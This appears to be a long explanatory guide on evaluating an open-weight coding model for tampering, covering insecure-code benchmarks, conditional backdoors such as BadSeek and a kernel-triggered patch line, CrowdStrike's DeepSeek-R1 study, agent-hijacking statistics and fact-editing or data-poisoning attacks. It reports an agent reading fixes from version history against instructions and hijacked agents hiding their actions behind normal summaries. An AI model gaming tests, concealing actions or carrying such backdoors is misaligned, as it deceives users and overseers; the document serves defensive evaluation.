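Static analysis is the quickest method, but it makes many mistakes. A program reads the source code without running it and flags known insecure patterns. One such pattern is a database query that includes whatever the customer typed, which lets an attacker type database commands (SQL injection). In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran two static analysis tools on 28,984 working pieces of AI-written code and also attacked each piece. The tools missed 40 percent of the code that the attacks broke and flagged 27 percent of the code that withstood them. Some of those flags may point to real flaws that the attacks didn't reach.

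*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an older comparison that looks worse, in which CodeQL, a widely used tool, found the targeted weakness in 18 percent of samples and people found it in 74 percent.

Running an exploit, a real attack on the finished program, gives stronger evidence. The tester must also run functional tests, because a program that does nothing withstands every attack. Even if the program works, a failed exploit shows only that it withstood that one attack. When Yu and colleagues tried variants of their exploits on a sample of tasks, the variants broke 7.3 percent of the code that had withstood the original. Exploits also take a lot of work to prepare. Of 236 known vulnerabilities the team selected, they could turn only 144 into working tests, mostly because they couldn't build the old software or reproduce the attack.

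Expert reviewers can find flaws that nobody wrote a test for, but they are slow. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches for $672. Only 67 of them were secure, and finding out which would mean reading all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that comes to $7,800. (Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells code security products.)

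Reviewers can also miss a flaw that looks like sound code. One task in that run involved the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. The compiler had recorded an array's new length before copying the data into it, whereas the secure version copies the data first and then records the length. Both versions pass every functional test, and a tired reviewer could easily approve the flawed one.

A sensible approach is to pass or fail code based on whether exploits work against it, run static analysis on all of the code, and have people read a sample plus the cases where the two methods give conflicting results.

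### What current models score

Several public benchmarks test code for function and security together. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392 tasks in which a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. In the original tests, exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. Newer models seem to do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs on 28 of the scenarios, in which 65 to 75 percent of working programs withstood every exploit.

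Later benchmarks used real projects instead of new programs, and the scores fell. In SusVibes, from Carnegie Mellon University, an agent has to rewrite 200 features removed from Python projects, each of which was once part of a security fix. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, and the tasks range from a single function to a whole source folder. In Yu and colleagues' CASE-Bench, the model fills in a missing region of one file. CWEval, which Santos de Moura and colleagues used, covers only single functions.

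| Benchmark | Model or run | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| BaxBench | 2026 run on 28 scenarios | 93% | 61% |
| SusVibes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25% |
| CASE-Bench | Average of six models | 57% | 13% |

Fable 5's rate of vulnerable code on a company's everyday work should be lower than the three quarters shown here, because the benchmarks consist of tasks on which human programmers are known to have made mistakes. The ranking of the rows also reflects differences between the tasks more than differences between the models. In a real project, the rule that makes code safe is often in another file. Yu and colleagues found that models that saw only the file they were editing wrote secure code for 2 percent of access-permission tasks, compared with 16 percent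 of tasks about memory errors.

A single average hides such differences. Veracode (2026), another security vendor, reported in October that models passed 62 percent of its tests on average, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73 percent. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the models avoided SQL injection in 83.7 percent of cases but cross-site scripting in only 18 percent. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser, for instance through a customer name displayed on an invoice page, so the billing company should look at that score before the average.

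Results can also be inflated because the original fixes are public, and some agents look them up or recall them from training. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that one agent looked up the answer in the project's version history on 163 of the 200 SusVibes tasks, despite instructions not to. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), Claude Opus 5's secure score drops from 46.4 to 32.4 percent when remembered solutions are excluded.

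Instructions can also affect how secure the code is. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", GPT-5.6-Sol's secure score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only 1.1 points. This is another reason to test under the product's real standing instructions. The company should also repeat the test when it changes models, because an upgrade can make the code less secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses they examined most closely.

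### The same task in two contexts

A backdoor that depends on a condition may leave the overall rate of insecure code almost unchanged. A tester can look for one with a paired-context test, which gives the model the same coding task twice and changes one detail unrelated to the code, such as the customer's country. If the code is reliably less secure with one country than with another, something other than the task is affecting it.

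A difference in the rate of insecure code may have an innocent cause. Sternfeld and colleagues found that changing a single character in a task description could turn secure code into vulnerable code. In one case, a typo in the word "otherwise" led DeepSeek-Coder 33B to leave out the check that prevents an archive's files from being written outside the intended folder. Paired tests therefore need neutral changes as controls. If replacing "a bakery" with "a florist" changes the rate of insecure code by four points, a four-point change for any other customer is not a reason for concern.

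Existing code has a larger effect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports that agents working on C and C++ projects wrote vulnerable code more often when the surrounding code was insecure, with an average gap of 35.4 percent. When Yu and colleagues inserted one insecure example into the material a model could read, the share of working but exploitable code rose by 6.3 points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points, so the added length doesn't explain the effect. A tester who compares a bank's project with a bakery's therefore can't tell whether a difference comes from the customer or from the existing code. The paired test works only if the surrounding code stays the same and only the name or description changes.

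### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike. It covers DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the answers.

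The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, including databases and cryptography. They told the model it was a code-generating assistant and in most cases added who the code was for: a type of organization, a place or group, or both. They sent each task five times in each of 121 such contexts, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

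DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

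In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website, using a prompt that combined several of these details. The model built a working site for a Uyghur community, but anybody could open its administrator's page. In 35 percent of attempts, the site stored passwords insecurely. A site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from the model itself.

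Each context produced 250 answers. With Tibet as the context, 68 were vulnerable, where about 48 would be normal. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 3 percent of the time, so a few such gaps should appear anyway when 120 contexts are compared against the plain prompt. The finding is more convincing because the significant drops in security included several related topics that the researchers had reason to suspect. The judge is a weak point because it is a model, and the word "Tibet" in a piece of code might change the grade it gives. A repeat of the study could avoid this by removing the changed detail before grading, or by testing the code with exploits.

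CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and doesn't claim to have found a planted backdoor. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply could have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that association could have affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow matter makes a model behave badly in others. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The size of the effect also fits an accident better than sabotage, because an attacker would gain little from a trigger that makes one extra answer in twelve insecure.

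### Two backdoors that researchers planted

Deliberate backdoors in coding models can be far more reliable. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) presents BadSeek, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with only its first layer changed. BadSeek behaves as if its standing instructions told it to put a script from the author's website into every web page it writes, though the text it receives contains no such instruction. It otherwise acts like the original.

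The author considers several ways to catch such a model and trusts none of them:

- Subtracting the original weights would show a difference, but an attacker could pass it off as a small improvement or rounding from quantization.
- Code review may come too late, because developers often run code before anybody reviews it. The planted flaw could also be as small as one wrong letter in the name of a software package.
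- Large prompt tests would miss a backdoor that depends on one particular standing instruction.
- Asking the model for its instructions did expose BadSeek, but the author thinks an attacker could easily train that away.

The author didn't measure how often any method succeeds, and these arguments slightly understate how easy BadSeek itself is to detect. It adds the script whenever it writes a web page, so a tester would find it by requesting a few pages and listing every outside address in them. The excuse about rounding is also weak, because quantization wouldn't change just one layer.

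*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published in 2026 by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor that is harder to find. Mada, who works for AISLE, altered models to add one extra line, which prints a harmless message, when they fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In any other code, they only fix the bug. The trigger is the concept of kernel code rather than a secret word. The models recognize kernel code from file paths and style, much as a programmer would.

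Mada did this to five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and tested them all on the same 941 bug-fixing prompts:

| Code to fix | Prompts | Answers with the extra line, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files used in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C code, including other operating systems | 162 | 0% |
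| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The unaltered models never added the line. The altered ones still fixed the bug every time, so their patches would pass a test that runs an exploit against the original bug, and a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would approve them. The prompts contain no suspicious phrase to search for.

A tester could still have caught any of the five models with a single kernel task by looking for lines the fix didn't need. The answers to the other 328 prompts would have revealed nothing, however carefully the tester read them. Mada therefore advises testing in the contexts an attacker would most want to target, and expects that defenders will also need to check a model's internal activity. The study didn't test either method as a way to detect such models. It also used a conspicuous marker, so it doesn't show whether an attacker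 could plant a subtle vulnerability with the same perfect reliability.

### A test for the billing company

The company can combine these lessons in one experiment.

1. **Tasks.** It assembles 200 short coding tasks, each with functional tests and an exploit. About 150 can come from public benchmarks, in the languages it uses. Its programmers write the other 50 from their own work, such as importing invoices, resetting passwords and logging payments, because a model can't have memorized those.
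2. **Contexts.** It runs every task in two neutral contexts (a bakery and a florist) and ten that an attacker might choose. These could include the company's own name, its product's folder names, its payment provider, a bank, a government office, a politically sensitive region, a date next year and a session inside the coding tool its programmers use, which was the condition in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration.
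3. **Models.** It gives all of this to both the volunteer's fine-tune and the base model, under identical settings. That makes 200 × 12 × 2 = 4,800 answers.
4. **Grading.** Besides running the tests and exploits, it has a program list every outside address, software package and system command in each answer. Anything that appears in only one context goes to a person. Without this step, BadSeek's script and Mada's extra line could both pass.

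The company first compares the fine-tune with the base model in the neutral contexts to see whether the volunteer's training made the code less secure in general. It then compares each of the ten contexts with a neutral one, task by task, using the same paired statistics as for the compressed copy. If the base model's results shift as much between contexts as the fine-tune's do, the volunteer probably didn't cause the shift.

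What the experiment can detect depends on how many tasks change between secure and insecure for no particular reason. The two neutral contexts provide an estimate. If that share is d, finding a true difference of size m with 80 percent probability takes about 7.9 × d / m² tasks at the usual 5 percent threshold. With ten contexts, the company should use a threshold of 0.5 percent for each to avoid false alarms, which raises the multiplier to about 13.3. If a quarter of the tasks change, the smallest differences it can reliably find are:

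| Number of tasks | One context, chosen beforehand | Ten contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 8 points |

A test with 200 tasks would probably miss an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported, and finding it among ten contexts would take about 500 tasks. Running each task several times helps somewhat, but less than adding new tasks. Even Yu and colleagues, with 145 tasks, six models and three runs of each, could reliably detect only differences of 5.6 points or more.

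Detecting a backdoor as dependable as Mada's takes far fewer tasks. Even if it fires in only half of the answers in the right context, the chance that ten tasks there all miss it is about one in a thousand, provided the grading recognizes what it adds. After the main experiment, the company would do better to try more contexts than more tasks. Fifty more contexts with ten tasks each would add only 500 answers per model.

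## What does a red-team pass add?

The coding tests look for flaws in the model's ordinary work. In a red-team pass, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. A tester might try to talk the billing company's assistant into showing another customer's invoice, or hide instructions in an uploaded document to see whether the assistant obeys them. Security researchers call it agent hijacking when a model that can take actions, such as sending email, follows instructions that an attacker hid in the material it was given.

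### Planning the pass

The company has five things to settle before the first attack:

1. **Harms.** It lists the outcomes that would hurt it most. Here these might be leaking an invoice, changing a supplier's bank details, helping with fraud, and running an unknown command on a programmer's computer.
2. **Attacks.** It works out who could attack and how. A customer can type messages all evening, while an outsider may only be able to get one document into the system.
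3. **Budget.** It sets the number of scenarios for each harm, the attempts at each scenario, and the hours that people will spend attacking by hand.
4. **Scoring.** It writes down what counts as a successful attack.
5. **Threshold.** It decides how many broken scenarios it will accept for each harm. If it waited for the results, it would be tempted to accept whatever the model scored.

Each harm needs its own result, because an average can hide the most serious one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tried to hijack an agent into doing five things. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. That average covers tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious script. The script attack succeeded often and could enable further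 attacks.

Known attacks are easy to reuse, but a model that withstands them can still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks specifically for an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their strongest new attack hijacked the agent in 81 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing attack. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so that an attack that happened to work on the first tasks wouldn't inflate the result.

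### Why a success rate needs a number of attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
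| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |

Two testers could thus report 2 percent and 87 percent for the same model and attack, and both would be right. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5 percent of 12,000 attempts. Yet at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

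Some published rates follow the opposite rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026), for example, counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so its rate falls as the number of attempts grows.

However, the formula is a poor forecast because real attempts aren't independent. Some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 4 percent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2 percent, but after 100 attempts only about 49 percent of the requests will have succeeded, rather than the 87 percent the formula predicts. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, whereas the formula predicts almost 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as an unknown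 that varies between requests.

An attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against several models came faster partway through, possibly because participants were reusing an attack that had worked. It's therefore safer to measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts than to estimate the results for 10 and 100 from the result for 1.

Simply repeating a harmful request can get a model to help with it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. A grading model found harmful help for half the requests, after finding none in their single-attempt test.

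But a grader's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers at random, 100 attempts at each request will produce at least one false alarm for 63 percent of requests. The choice of grader can also decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. Keyword matching counted 96.0 percent of these attacks as successes, while the grading model counted 2.7 percent. Many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. People should read every reported success that could lead to a model being rejected, and a sample of the failures.

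The billing company might plan 25 scenarios for each of its four harms, with 20 attempts at each scenario, or 2,000 attempts in all. If no invoice leaks, it has 500 clean attempts for that harm. Attempts at the same scenario are too alike to count separately, so the company can't use the 3/n rule to put the failure rate below 0.6 percent. Based on the 25 scenarios, up to 11 percent of similar scenarios might still produce a leak within 20 attempts. If the company finds this too high, it needs more scenarios.

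### What the tools automate

Several free tools automate the repetitive work. garak, which NVIDIA maintains, sends stock attacks called probes to a model, runs detectors over the answers and counts the failures. Microsoft's PyRIT is a kit for building attacks that can reword prompts, have one model attack another over a whole conversation, and score the replies. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for running tests, including tests of agents with tools, and keeps a full log of each run. CAISI uses Inspect for its agent tests.

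The AI vulnerability database AVID has published garak results for a version of Kimi K2 that Together AI hosted. The model's pass rate on prompt injection depended on the probe. AVID (2026) reports that it passed 38 of 256 attempts (15 percent) on one probe, and other AVID reports list 98 of 256 (38 percent) on a second and 227 of 256 (89 percent) on a third. For a well-known jailbreak, AVID lists a score of 100 percent, but from only three attempts. A model that failed 60 percent of attempts would still pass all three about 6 percent of the time.

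People still have to choose the harms, write scenarios about invoices and bank details, and check the grader. They also have to invent attacks, because anyone, including the model's maker, can download the stock ones. Human attackers cost more. Gray Swan's competition ran for three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. It has since become a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

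The competition also suggests that the attacks most worth buying or borrowing are those that have broken a hard-to-break model. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks against every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. These are an easy first check, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model can resist attacks.

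### Cisco's test of eight open models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco attacked eight open-weight models with 1,024 standalone prompts each. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo pursue 96 harmful aims in conversations of five to ten turns with the models, adjusting its approach after each reply.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
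|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

A company that tested only single prompts would have rated Qwen3 32B, about the size of the volunteer's model, as slightly safer than Gemma 3 1B. In conversations, attacks succeeded more than three times as often on Qwen as on Gemma. Chang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the makers' priorities, since Google stressed safety while Meta and Mistral left more of it to developers. Another possible explanation is that Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, sometimes fails to carry out harmful requests it has accepted.

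The conversations also gave the attacker more tries. Seven independent attempts at 13.1 percent each would succeed 63 percent of the time, almost exactly the average success rate for conversations. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of asking again. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both conducted the conversations and scored them. Cisco also sells protection against such attacks. The paper reports 499 conversations across all models. If each model had about 62, the gap between Gemma and Mistral is too large to be chance, but the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen could be.

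### US government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so filters in DeepSeek's service did not affect the results. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

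CAISI has published less on the security of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. In November 2025, it assessed the abilities, censorship and popularity of Kimi K2 Thinking but reported no hijacking or jailbreak results. In Gray Swan's competition, which partly fills that gap, 4.8 percent of attacks on the model succeeded. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, but it doesn't cover hijacking.

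The fullest recent security results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the Chinese model with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several American models. CAISI gave an agent simulated email, calendar and document data and tried 31 public hijacking attacks. For each model, harmful task and attack route, it picked the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured how often that attack succeeded on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

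CAISI then had a program search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The search covered only one harmful task and one attack route, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks without a malicious framing, it never refused. A red team that tried only openly malicious requests would have missed this.

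CAISI isn't a neutral party. Its DeepSeek announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the GLM-5.2 results show that weak resistance isn't a fixed trait of Chinese models, and one model's score poorly predicts the next model's. Z.ai has since announced GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Moonshot AI has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). A company considering either model would need to run new tests on it.

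### Testing the whole application

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their providers' safeguards switched on and the Chinese ones as bare weights, because that is how customers would receive them. This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between a service and a download. It doesn't show which model is more robust without safeguards, since the American providers' filters may have stopped some of the attacks.

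The billing company will add its own instructions, filters and permissions, and these can matter more than the model. If the assistant has no tool for changing bank details, an attacker can't make it change them. If the product locks an account after ten refused requests, an attacker can't make 100 attempts from it. Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked across many models and scenarios, and they recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the decisions that control the agent. Only a test of the finished product can show whether such limits work.

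An application can also be less safe than its model. For example, a faulty search tool could give the model every customer's invoices, which it might then reveal. Hijacking tests need the real tools too, because the assistant does the damage through its actions. A hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's instruction and then give the user a normal-looking summary. To account for this, in most scenarios Gray Swan used a program to check the agent's actions and a grading model to check whether its reply concealed them.

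The company should base its decision to accept a model on tests of the application, but these take more work than testing the bare model, and the company has to repeat them whenever a tool, filter or instruction changes. The results also can't be compared with published ones. A short test of the bare model is therefore worth running to choose between candidates and to find out how much depends on the filter. If the bare model fails half the scenarios and the application fails none, one faulty filter update could expose all of those failures.

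### Attackers outside and makers inside

A red-team pass measures how well a model resists outsiders, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor the maker planted, and searching for unknown triggers takes other methods. Attackers, human or automated, usually improve an attack by watching for signs of progress, such as a hesitant refusal or a partial answer. A backdoor may give no such sign until the exact trigger appears, so the model that responds in French to "marigold" could refuse every jailbreak in the test and still have its backdoor.

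A bad result doesn't indicate sabotage either. R1-0528 complied with nearly every malicious request under a jailbreak, but weak safety training would produce the same behavior, and anyone could see it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If such a difference depends on a trigger, more jailbreak attempts are unlikely to expose it. The volunteer's fine-tune could likewise withstand all 2,000 attempts and still contain a backdoor.

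## Why do small edits to facts or opinions escape notice?

A planted change doesn't need a trigger. Someone could alter the volunteer's model so that it misstates the sales figure at which a small business must register for tax. Every customer who asked would get the same wrong number, while the model behaved normally on every other subject. The billing company could find this error with a single question, but only if it thought to ask about that figure.

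### How one fact changes in the weights

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes certain layers of a language model as a kind of lookup table for facts such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". As the model reads the subject, "the Eiffel Tower", it forms a pattern of numbers that serves as a key. A block of weights turns the key into a second pattern, the value, which makes the object, "Paris", a likely next word. An edit adjusts that block so that the same key produces the value for "Rome".

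Other facts mostly stay intact because they have different keys. In the simplest kind of edit, the effect on each key is proportional to its overlap with the edited key. A 2 percent overlap produces about 2 percent of the change, which is usually too little to alter which word is most likely.

The old fact also often stays in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) switched off a small part of the edited weights, typically under 10 percent, and the model preferred its original answer again for 68 to 82 percent of the edits they tested. They conclude that an edit suppresses the old fact without erasing it. This would explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still give its country as France.

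Holmov and colleagues also measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Model | Original | After an edit to one fact | After an edit to 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 17.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.66 |

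The two columns of edits come from different methods, so 1,000 changes can do less damage than one. Some single-fact edits ruined GPT-2 XL, an old model, so badly that almost any test would reveal the problem. The increases for the two newer models are small enough that a company might blame them on fine-tuning or quantization.

### What the benchmarks missed

The best-known example is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percent.

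That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would expect one altered fact about the moon landing to affect a toxicity score. Mithril also had a stake in the result, since it was building a tool to prove where models come from. Still, the demonstration shows how little difference there was to find. Huynh later described the model as essentially the original "modulo the moon landing fact", in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

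Han and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which they tried 1,025 false medical statements on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The edits changed about 1.1 percent of the weights, and perplexity stayed the same. They then wrote 1,048 false statements about the subjects of questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited these into Llama 3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36 percent of the questions. A test that covers the edited facts therefore makes the change obvious, even though almost two thirds of the answers stayed the same.

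False facts can also enter through training data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, researchers at New York University replaced some of the text on 60 medical topics in the Pile, a popular training dataset, with AI-written misinformation. TechSpot reports that when misinformation made up only 0.001 percent of the training data, over 7 percent of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information. Yet the compromised models did about as well as untouched ones on all five medical benchmarks.

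Models trained on larger doses also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers hadn't targeted. The benchmarks may have missed this harm partly because of their format. As Han and colleagues note, most medical benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option from a list but still write something false in its own words. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* likewise found that poisoned fine-tuning didn't markedly lower scores on medical benchmarks.

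The New York researchers had more success with a program that compares medical claims in a model's output with a database of established relationships. According to NYU Langone, their hospital, the program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation. It checks the answers users receive, so nobody has to guess beforehand which fact is wrong.

### The chance of asking the right question

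Suppose a model knows a million facts and someone has changed one. If a benchmark asks about 2,000 different facts chosen at random, the chance that it includes the changed one is

2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2 percent.

For a 95 percent chance, it would have to ask about 950,000 facts.

If someone has changed several facts, the formula for repeated attack attempts gives the approximate chance that at least one of the 2,000 questions touches a changed fact:

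| Facts changed | Chance of touching at least one | Average number of questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2 |

The benchmark would probably not reveal even 1,000 changed facts. Two wrong answers out of 2,000 lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, server load alone moved a model's maths score by 0.3 points.

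Most benchmarks are public, so an attacker can read the questions and change a fact that none of them covers. The chance of detection is then close to zero, however long the benchmark is.

### Comparing the facts that matter

The billing company only needs to check the facts its customers rely on, perhaps 400 of them, such as tax rates, filing deadlines, invoice requirements and the fees of common payment providers. It asks both the fine-tune and the base model about each fact in three wordings, which produces 2,400 short answers. Someone then looks up the correct answer wherever the two models disagree.

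Suppose an attacker has changed one fact that matters to users of billing software. The company's list contains 70 percent of such facts, the questions bring out the change 90 percent of the time, and the reviewer recognizes it 95 percent of the time. The chance of finding it is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 60 percent.

That is about 300 times the random benchmark's chance, with a similar number of prompts. These percentages are invented, but the result depends mainly on how well the list covers the facts an attacker would choose. For a fact picked at random from the million, 400 questions would have a 0.04 percent chance of including it, though a wrong date for a medieval battle wouldn't do this company's customers much harm.

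Comparing the fine-tune with its base model also leaves fewer facts to check. If the two disagree on 5 percent of the 400 facts for harmless reasons, the company has 20 to look up. Without the base model, it would have to check all 400 and then work out which errors were ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate edits.

However, the base model may contain the same false fact, for example if somebody poisoned its original training data. The company should therefore also compare the answers with official sources wherever an error could cost a customer money. It should ask about each fact directly too, since a question about a related fact could miss the edit.

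It is much safer for the product to take tax rates from a table that the company maintains than to rely on what the model learned in training. But Han and colleagues warn that an altered model could still steer users to wrong information when it looks things up.

### Searching for traces of an edit

Some edits can be detected because they make the new answer unusually probable. Holmov and colleagues found that the original GPT-2 XL gave its own answers an average probability of 4.5 percent, while the edited model gave the new answers 87 percent.

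*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used such signs to train a detector on two older models and four editing methods. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall as Moonshot's trigger score does, ranged from 98 percent for the easiest method to about 54 percent for the hardest, where guessing would score about 50. A detector trained on edits to an original model also worked on edited fine-tunes of it. The billing company could therefore train a detector on edits to the base model, but it would still need a list of facts to check and would have to guess the editing method.

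In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a list by training models to identify the inserted answer, such as "Rome", from an edited block of weights. For single-fact edits in four LLMs, the trained models identified it 88 to nearly 100 percent of the time, without access to the original weights or the question. Removing the strongest components of the edited block restored the original answer in 63 percent of cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 94 percent for GPT-2 XL.

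These results are impressive, but the methods are designed to detect one kind of change. The volunteer's model has also been through ordinary fine-tuning, which alters many weights for legitimate reasons, and an attacker could insert a fact the same way. The 2024 detection paper leaves edits made by fine-tuning to future work. For now, a white-box search can add evidence of tampering, but finding nothing is a poor reason to skip the 400 questions.

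### Slanted answers

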